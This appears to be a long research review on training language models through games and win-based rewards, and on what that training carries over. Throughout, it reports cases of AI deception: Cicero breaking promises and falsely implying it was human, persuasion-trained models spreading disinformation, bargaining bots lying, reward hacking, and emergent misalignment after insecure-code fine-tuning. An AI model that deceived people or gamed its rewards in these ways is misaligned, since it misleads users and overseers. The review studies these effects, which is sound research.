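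Brief text and unfaithful text cause different problems for people who oversee a model. If the Assassin writes only "I agree", a reader can see that it hasn't explained its plan. The chess model's reasoning is more misleading because it looks like an explanation. A reader can compare it with the move on the board, but in a longer task the mismatch may be visible only after the model has acted. Someone who relies on the reasoning to predict that action would be worse off than someone who knew they had no explanation.

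Unreadable text may also contain information that the model uses. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in 2025 that removing unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. This suggests that the passages were useful, although removing them could also have disrupted the surrounding text. If they were useful, shortening or deleting such passages to make the reasoning easier for people to read would make the model perform worse.

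A second language model might be able to interpret the reasoning for an overseer, but shared training does not guarantee it. Sullivan and Koller found that models from separate reinforcement learning runs developed different ways of writing, even when the runs started from the same model and used the same data.

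## Does rewarding victory teach deception?

In Werewolf, poker and negotiation, a player can win by making someone believe something false. Training on game outcomes reinforces false statements when they help the player win. How worrying this is depends on whom the statement misleads, what they agreed to, and whether it was just a mistake.

### Bluffs, lies and mistakes

A bluff that the rules allow misleads only people who chose to play a game with bluffing. Werewolf works only if the werewolves pretend to be villagers, so Ye and colleagues had good reason to label a werewolf's speech as desirable if the werewolf survived the next vote.

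People who play Werewolf accept that other players may lie about their roles. Deception outside a game misleads people who never agreed to it, such as voters, developers who test a model, or customers who are told something false about a product.

Models also make false claims without aiming to mislead. A model writing an ad for a phone case may name a plausible material that the product information doesn't mention. Training on results can make such mistakes more common if buyers like them, because the reward doesn't depend on why the model made the claim.

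Researchers can rarely establish a model's aims, so some define deception without referring to them. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their survey therefore counts bluffs by Pluribus, a poker program, as well as lies told to people in everyday life. *The Point of No Return* (2026) also uses one label for a card player who misstates the cards played and a car seller who hides a known defect. A shared label makes false statements easier to count but gives little information about how much harm they do.

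### Is bluffing a legitimate skill?

Some games can't be played well without bluffing. Kuhn Poker is played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and a bet adds one chip to the two already in the pot. Suppose the first player checks. If the second player bets only with a king, a first player with a queen can safely fold to every bet, so the second player wins nothing extra by betting.

Suppose the second player always bets with a king and bets with a jack with probability b. A first player who calls with a queen risks one chip to win three. The jack and the king are equally likely, so calling breaks even when 3b = 1, that is, when the second player bluffs with one jack in three. An opponent who knows this strategy knows that one bet in four against a queen is a bluff, so the bluff hides the card without misleading the opponent about the odds.

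*we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls lying in a game that rewards it "at worst banal, and at best actively rational". On this view, a model that bluffs well in poker or Werewolf has simply learned to play the game.

A common concern is that a model that learns to deceive in a game may also deceive outside it. A model trained to win at Werewolf could learn to lie only when the prompt assigns it the werewolf role, or it could learn to say whatever gets listeners to vote its way. Both habits earn the same reward in Werewolf, so the win rate can't show which one the model has learned. The Among Us crewmates that invented evidence had no role to hide, so their behavior fits the second habit better.

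This reply applies more strongly to language models than to Pluribus, which can only make poker moves. A language model uses the same parameters to play Werewolf and to advise a customer. El and Zou cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on narrow sets of unsafe examples led to harmful or deceptive behaviour on other subjects. But those examples were not moves in a game, and a model might treat a bluff differently when the rules allow it.

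### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Much of the argument about games and deception concerns Cicero, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves at the same time. Players need allies to advance, but no promise is binding and usually only one player wins.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe a system with separate parts for planning and for writing messages. They did not rely on self-play alone, because an earlier program trained that way had learned habits that human allies did not share.

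Before each move, the planner predicted what every player would do. It assumed that player i wanted a good result but would stay fairly close to ordinary human play:

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, π_−i stands for the other players' policies, and u_i is the expected value of the result. The anchor policy τ_i imitates what people did in similar positions after similar conversations, and λ sets how strongly it counts. This is the KL penalty of RLHF, with human players in place of the original language model. At each step of its calculation, the planner gave an action a probability proportional to

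τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a)/λ)

where Q_i(a) is the action's expected value. Suppose people attack 10% of the time and otherwise play safe, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1 the formula raises the probability of an attack to 23%, and with λ at 0.03 to 76%.

Cicero's own moves were less closely tied to human habits. It chose the action with the highest value of u_i + λ log τ_i(a), with λ set to only 0.003. Suppose an outright win is worth 1, and people who make a certain promise keep it 99% of the time. Cicero would break that promise if doing so was worth at least 0.014 more than keeping it.

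The messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people. Bakhtin and colleagues paired each training message with an "intent", the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. They estimated these intents with a model trained only on conversations in which the players seemed truthful, so that the intents would match the messages.

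During play, the planner supplied the intent for each message, which consisted of the move Cicero currently planned to make and whichever of the recipient's likely moves would help Cicero most. Filters then removed nonsensical messages, messages that contradicted the intent, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

Rewards for winning therefore shaped Cicero's moves much more than its language, which came mainly from imitating people. The last filter was an exception because it selected messages by their effect on the game's result.

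Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and won a tournament with 21 participants.

### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta AI's page about the system likewise presents its honesty as a strength. Park and colleagues looked through the published games and called Cicero "an expert liar". They gave several examples:

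- Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise.
- Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

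Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said that Cicero did not intentionally betray its allies but sometimes changed its mind. This was possible because Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could match its plan when made but not later. Park and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the North Sea example, because Cicero had planned the attack before it reassured England.

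*we need to talk about cicero* acknowledges that Cicero could in theory have revised its plan between every pair of messages, but rejects this as an absurd defence. A promise is of little use to an ally if the speaker's plans can change every few seconds. By this standard, Cicero deceived people even if each message matched its plan at the time.

Another possible explanation is Cicero's design. An intent was a list of moves, which cannot express a promise to defend England if someone invades. The language model may have written what people in that position usually write, and people who are about to betray an ally often reassure it. Cicero's messages also sometimes contradicted its plan by mistake. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan.

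Betraying an ally is an accepted part of Diplomacy, so most of these examples are closer to bluffing than to fraud. The message about the girlfriend is harder to excuse because it was a false statement about the world outside the game and suggested to a person that Cicero was human. The website disclosed to its users that it took part in AI research, but the players did not know a program was in their game.

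Examples don't show how often Cicero broke its word. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that programs were taking part. A second program compared the moves that players promised in their messages with the moves they made:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
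|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it also wrote about twice as many messages. The totals per player per game were nearly equal, at 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people. These figures are rough, because only about half of the cases that the detection program flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten real cases. It also could not distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

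The players' impressions were also weak evidence. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, but they correctly identified only five lies in the messages between people.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but probably not because of its messages. When copies of Cicero played one another, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 territories to a player's final total, which could be chance, while starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8. People also took up only 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions, compared with 21.1% of one another's. Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Cicero did mislead people, but calling it an "expert liar" overstates its skill. Its record is poor evidence that rewarding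 wins teaches a model to lie.

### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this more directly. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models were rewarded for the wording itself, in settings where the audience had not agreed to any bluffing. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to the source material.

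The 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini also commented on the two messages, m_1 and m_2, that the model wrote from each source a. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

One training method, rejection fine-tuning, is a form of filtered behaviour cloning. It imitates only the winning message, m_w, and the reasoning before it, by reducing the loss

L_RFT = −log π(m_w | a)

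The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict each character's comments, t_i:

L_TFB = L_RFT − Σ_i log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)

A vote credits a whole message, while a comment can indicate which part worked. El and Zou expected that learning to predict comments would help the model write better messages.

After training, each model competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. According to the paper's abstract, sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% rise in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of the simulated choices.

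Two of these pairs combine different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing came from Llama after text feedback. In the election task, the gain came from Llama and the increase in disinformation came from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from the same experiment, which trained Qwen with text feedback.

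### How often the trained models misbehaved

GPT-4o checked the messages for misbehaviour by answering yes-or-no questions about them. The table gives the share of messages that it flagged:

| Check and model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
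| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in elections, Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Populist language in elections, Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media, Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
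| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media, Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Large percentage increases can come from small counts. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024. If the pitches are independent, the difference would typically vary by about 7 through chance alone, so this result means little by itself. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation, from about 58 to 71 statements, is also within the range of chance. The 188.6% rise on social media, from 17 to 49 posts, is too large to dismiss as chance.

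Nine of the ten rows increased under both methods, which is harder to attribute to chance than an increase in any single row. El and Zou also report small variations across three runs, but these runs repeated the check on the same messages, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

Bigger gains with the audience did not always come with more misbehaviour. Llama won more support on social media while its disinformation fell. In sales, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's win rate by only 0.1 points, yet its misrepresentation rose by more than half. Some of the change may therefore come from fine-tuning a model on its own messages, however those messages are chosen. El and Zou compared the fine-tuned models with models that had not been fine-tuned, but a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would be a better baseline.

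The checks also measure something narrower than their names suggest. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked for numbers in a post that were missing from the source. This catches a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. It would also flag a true number that the model had learned in pretraining, and miss a false claim without numbers. The sales check tested whether a pitch recommended or justified unfair or deceptive practices, not whether its claims were true.

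El and Zou compared each check with human judgements on 20 messages. Most checks agreed well with the human judgements, but 20 messages are too few to tell whether a check wrongly flags one message in 100. An error rate that small matters in sales, where the check flagged only one to three messages in 100. Even a correct flag doesn't establish intent to deceive. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, but this could have been an ordinary guess.

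### Would a different audience change the result?

El and Zou repeated the training with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The models again became more popular, but the side effects changed. Averaged over both models and both methods, misrepresentation rose 18.0% and populist language rose 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose 9.2% on average because one large increase outweighed decreases in the other three cases. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language are therefore more dependable than the increase in disinformation, although the most striking number in the abstract is for disinformation.

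Real people slightly preferred the trained model's product descriptions, but the test involved just 38 participants and 49 products. Participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test measured persuasion and not whether anyone came to believe something false. El and Zou note that real audiences might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. A real buyer can also return the wrong product, while the simulated customers never found out that a product was wrong.

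### Does reinforcement learning have the same effect?

El and Zou's two methods train models to imitate winning messages, without reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE or GRPO. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used GRPO and a related method, CISPO, to train a model on bargaining profits.

A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and price offers for groceries such as rice or soap. Each had a private limit: the most the buyer would pay, v_B, or the least the seller would accept, v_S. They made a deal at price p once the buyer's offer reached the seller's, and the seller's reward was

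(p − v_S) / (v_B − v_S)

The buyer earned the rest of the gain, and both earned nothing if they made no deal. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even at a cost. Withholding information without lying scored 2, so the scale allows for ordinary discretion in bargaining.

Models misled each other even before this training. In games where one side knew both sides' limits, five current models averaged honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3 when they played the informed side. Their misleading claims did not help them, since the informed side got only 28% to 42% of the available gain.

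Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B in one role against an untrained partner. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain and the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% to 47% and lowered honesty by up to 0.72. With CISPO, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. The reward had no term for honesty, and a small KL penalty did not prevent the decline.

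When one model learned both roles by playing itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together earned less in some conditions. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO when neither side knew the other's limit. The buyer's score fell only with CISPO, by 0.12.

This supports El and Zou's finding with a different kind of training, but it covers one small model with written reasoning turned off, and the judge was again a language model. It is also unclear how much the trained model lied in its messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the messages stayed bland while the model's price offers became more extreme. The judge's input included both, so the lower honesty scores may partly reflect harder bargaining.

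## What carries over from games to other tasks?

El and Zou, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues, measured how models behaved on the tasks used to train them. Developers often hope that training a model on games will also affect how it does other tasks, which researchers call transfer. Transfer can be useful, as when a model that has practised poker solves more mathematics problems, or harmful, as when a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests starts giving malicious advice.

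Both kinds of claim need a control, such as a copy of the model whose training differs in only one respect. Comparing scores from before and after training shows that something changed, but not which part of the training changed it.

### Poker practice and mathematics scores

Liu and colleagues tested their self-play models on eight sets of reasoning questions, six of them in mathematics. The table gives average scores before training, after imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model, and after self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and the negotiation game:

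| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play. Llama, which had already had that training, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on reasoning, gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore partly train the same skills as ordinary post-training, such as working through a problem in steps and then committing to an answer. Playing more than one game made little difference here, since a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base that played only Kuhn Poker reached 43.4, 1.1 points below the copy that played all three games.

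Liu and colleagues propose that habits of thought carry over from games. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the game-trained model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The habits occur in both settings, but these counts don't show that training on games caused the model to use them in mathematics, where working through cases is a standard technique.

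Three specialist models, each trained on only one game (tic-tac-toe, poker or negotiation), also played unfamiliar games. In Pig Dice, a game of chance, all three won between 97.6% and 98.8% of their games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while the untrained model won 0.2%. Most of that improvement must come from something all three training games teach, probably how to read rules and reply with a valid move. When the specialists played Pig Dice against each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. This gap could reflect skill with probabilities carried over from poker.

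### How much does winning add?

GameSmith, in which Li and colleagues had a language model write new games, makes it easier to separate the effect of rewarding wins from other effects of the training, because the training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, the model being trained imitates the moves and written reasoning of the larger Qwen3-32B, which plays the games against itself. This stage has no reward for winning. In the second, the model plays against itself and learns from the results.

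Li and colleagues also distilled copies of each model from the same larger model on other material, with the same amount of text. One copy learned from Liu and colleagues' three games, another from logic, spatial and mathematics problems that are not games. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests:

| Model | Before | Non-game problems | Three games | GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
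|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play, the stage that rewards winning, accounts for 2.4 of the 19.4 points that the whole process adds to Qwen3-4B-Base, or 12%. For the other models, its share ranges from 3% to 16%. These figures use CRAB, the better of the two baselines. With RAE, the other baseline, self-play added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base. When Li and colleagues repeated some of their tests, the averages changed by up to 0.4 points, so gains of 0.2 or 0.3 could be measurement noise.

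Even the 2.4 points may not all come from winning. Li and colleagues report a selected checkpoint from each self-play run but the final one from each distillation run, which favours self-play a little. Self-play also penalised responses longer than 15,360 tokens, and the reasoning tests cut responses off at 8,192, so a model that learned to finish sooner could score higher without reasoning any better.

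For this model, using games instead of other problems adds little in the first stage. Distillation on non-game problems gains 15.3 points, compared with 17.0 for the new games. The games have a larger advantage on Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM, at about 3 points, but on Mistral the non-game problems are 5.8 points better. This is a demanding comparison for the games, since 43% of the non-game examples were competition mathematics and Li and colleagues kept only those with correct answers. Even so, the results suggest that most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the reasoning is about.

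The improvement varied by skill, which is some evidence that the content of the games matters too. On Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation raised logical deduction by 28.5 points, keeping track of positions and objects by 18.9, mathematics by 13.2 and factual knowledge by 6.7. Games involve a lot of deduction and few facts. Self-play then raised deduction by another 6.5 points, more than any other skill. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average score rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23.

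Rewarding wins accounted for only a small share of the gain in GameSmith, but Liu and colleagues' model gained 10.5 points, on a different set of tests, from self-play with no distillation before it. Rewarding wins can apparently improve a model that has had little training in reasoning, and adds much less once the model has imitated a stronger one.

### Would random rewards have done as well?

A reward can raise test scores even when it is unrelated to the quality of the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO but decided each reward by a coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

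If random rewards can also raise reasoning scores, a rise after training on games is weak evidence that the model learned anything from winning. Reinforcement learning could instead have brought out abilities the model already had.

One such ability may be writing out mathematics as computer code, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% after training with random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%. This is only about half the gain from random rewards, so the model must also have become more accurate within each style.

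Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update moves a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, training stops lowering the probability of a token that starts at 0.9 when it reaches 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. For a token that starts at 0.01, training stops lowering the probability at 0.008 and stops raising it at 0.012. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so clipping shifts the model towards what it already tends to write. Liu and colleagues used the same 20% limit, so this effect could be present in their self-play runs.

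Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, also mostly failed to improve with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

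Memorised tests cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on synthetic problems too. The researchers compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its training on mostly web text and one from soon after its developers had switched to selected, task-focused material. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version 0.6. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference between the versions must come from what each had already learned.

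In the run that improved most, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The averages are more reliable than this figure, because picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses the information about correct answers that the random reward left out.

The prompt mattered as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with strings of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice in presenting answers in the format the test requires.

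### What this means for the game results

Liu and colleagues argue that random rewards cannot explain their gains, because training against an opponent that moved at random gave partly random results and made the model collapse. But those results still contain information, because they depend on how well the model plays. A closer control would keep the games and the training method but replace every result with a coin toss.

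GameSmith provides better evidence that the game results matter. CRAB scored higher than RAE on all four models, although the two runs differed only in the baseline. This difference would be surprising if any reward at all were enough to bring out hidden abilities.

Nonetheless, the models that gained most are the kind we would expect from the random-reward studies. Octothinker, which had an extra stage of training to prepare it for reinforcement learning, gained 8.0 points from training on Liu and colleagues' games, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0. Developers using a different base model can't assume they will get the headline gain.

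A reward for winning could be informative and still make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test for this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 50%. The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the original has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once, which is almost level with the trained model.

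In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared a model before and after self-play, in which it set itself coding problems and solved them. Self-play helped when the model had few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original model was slightly ahead, though the difference could be chance. They also argue that self-play can never produce a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. This limit matters little in practice, because a solution that would take the original model a billion attempts to find is effectively new. Their experiments covered two small models and no competitive games, so the results only make it plausible that game training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

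### From insecure code to malicious advice

Habits from games can carry over to tasks where they are useless. After Li and colleagues trained four models on game moves with the reasoning removed, three of them wrapped between 68% and 79% of their answers to ordinary test questions in square brackets, as if the answers were game moves. None of the models did this before this training.

A change in a model's conduct would matter much more than a formatting error such as a stray bracket. The best evidence that narrow training can cause such a change comes from outside games. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.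 In answer to harmless questions that had nothing to do with code, it also recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

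Betley and colleagues used stronger controls than those behind most claims of useful transfer. Copies trained in the same way on secure code did not change like this, and neither did copies trained to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also caused no comparable change when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Because the code was identical, they suggest that the model learns the intent that the examples imply, which is malicious when the code secretly harms the user but not when the user requested the flaw.

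The effect also depends on how close a question is to the training examples. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to continue lists of numbers. The continuations it trained on included figures such as 666 and 911 and came from an earlier model that had been told to be evil. GPT-4o gave the most misaligned answers when the questions followed the format of the number lists. An evaluation that asks only ordinary questions can therefore miss a change that appears when a prompt resembles the training examples.

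Fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. Betley and colleagues cite work by other researchers who found this effect. It is relevant to game training because Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat from a flawed pass-or-fail reward, even though no one intended them to.

### Telling the model that the behaviour is expected

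If the intent implied by the training examples causes the harm, changing what the examples imply should reduce it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added a short instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then tested the model without that instruction.

In a simple case, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on Spanish answers written in capital letters, and it ordinarily learned both habits. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish, so the model did not adopt it as a general habit.

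The next experiments used training examples of insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each of the three normally caused some emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly removed it in each case.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the trait less surprising. This could matter because the training gradient shrinks as the trait becomes more likely. If a model has a single score for choosing a trait and gives the trait probability p, the gradient that raises the score is 1 − p. If the instruction raised p from 0.1 to 0.95, for example, the gradient would fall from 0.9 to 0.05, leaving little for training to change. Results with different wordings support this explanation. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code worked, while a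 similar one that did not mention errors had no effect.

Inoculation kept the bad behaviour from spreading, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Likewise, telling a model in training that a certain cheat is allowed might prevent bad behaviour on other tasks but leave it just as likely to cheat at the game. Even after inoculation, the prompt "You write insecure code" still brought out malicious answers on other subjects, and Tan and colleagues could not fully explain why.

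These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies fixed examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own behaviour, so an instruction that invites cheating could also make it find the cheat sooner. In a separate study of inoculation, Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which using such prompts during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking. Anthropic also notes in that study that it is hard to predict which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

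### Does fair play change a model's conduct?

None of these four studies trained a model to win fairly and then checked how it treated people in other situations. Liu et al. and Li et al. trained models on games, but measured reasoning and play, not honesty or willingness to do harm. Betley et al. and Tan et al. measured conduct, but after training on insecure code, cheating and other unusual examples.

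The control in which users asked for insecure code gives some reason to expect that training a model to lie in Werewolf does little harm. The prompt tells the model that it is a werewolf and that the rules allow it to hide this, so lying is part of the task. On Betley and colleagues' account, such a lie implies no malice towards anyone outside the game.

The recorder solos suggest the opposite, because they show that harmless examples can also cause some misalignment. Game prompts also don't always include a reason for the deception that training rewards. For example, the evidence that crewmates invented in Among Us is more like the unexplained flaws in the code than the requested ones.

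It is also unclear how far results from imitation apply to training on wins. All 6,000 of Betley and colleagues' training examples contained a flaw. In a game, honest and dishonest moves both earn rewards, and the model may lie in only a small share of its moves, which could dilute the effect. But training would reinforce lies the model came up with itself, for as long as they led to wins.

A direct test could train some copies of a model on a game that rewards bluffing, some on a game of similar difficulty without bluffing, and some on the bluffing game with rewards decided by coin tosses instead of results. Researchers would then ask every copy Betley and colleagues' questions. Because misalignment is strongest when a prompt resembles the training, they would also need to test the copies on tasks that resemble the game but involve people who have not agreed to be misled, such as negotiating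 a refund with a customer.

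## What narrows the gap between winning and the intended goal?

A model can win in a way its designers did not want because the game's code has errors, because training amplifies a cheat the model already tries occasionally, or because an innocent-looking move sets up a later exploit. Researchers have tested a remedy for each. They have also found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can make its cheating harder to detect.

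### Checking the game before training

When a language model writes the games, bugs are easy to miss because people may never read the code. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the new games for GameSmith, so they limited what the generated code could do. A fixed program assigns the rewards, describes the position to each player and conceals hidden cards. GPT-5 wrote only a few functions, such as those that decide which moves are legal and who has won.

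Each game then had to pass replay tests. A program starts two copies of a game from the same random seed, so that both deal the same cards, then makes the same moves in each and compares them. To look for leaks, it swaps the opponent's hidden cards in one copy and checks that the player still sees the same text until the showdown. The outcome test checks that games end and that the two rewards add up to zero. The rule test checks that changing a rule affects the game, and the encoding test checks that the game plays the same when the board is written in different symbols. The playability test checks that a simple program that maximises its own score can play the game properly.

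For the agreement check, Qwen3-32B, a model from a different family, wrote its own version of each game from the written rules, without seeing GPT-5's code. Li and colleagues rejected the game if the two versions gave different results in any of 60 replays.

Four of the replay tests rejected none of GPT-5's games, which could mean that the games were sound or that the tests were useless. To find out, Li and colleagues planted bugs in the three original games, making 30 faulty versions. At least one check caught each of them:

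| Planted bug | Faulty versions | Caught by (number caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser swapped | 3 | Agreement (3) |
| Rewards do not add up to zero | 6 | Outcome (6), agreement (6), rule (3), playability (1) |
| Game never ends | 3 | Outcome (3), agreement (3), rule (1), playability (1) |
| Labels for moves corrupted | 6 | Outcome (6), agreement (6), rule (3), playability (1) |
| Opponent's hidden information leaked | 4 | Leak test (4) |
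| Rule change has no effect | 3 | Rule (3) |
| No trade benefits both players | 2 | Playability (2), agreement (2), rule (1) |
| One way of writing the board changes the result | 3 | Encoding (3) |

Swapping the winner and the loser is the worst of these bugs for training on wins, because the model would learn to lose. Every replay test missed it, since the rewards still added up to zero and all copies of the game contained the same error. Only the independent version exposed it, but that version did not detect leaks, which change what a player sees without changing the result of a given series of moves.

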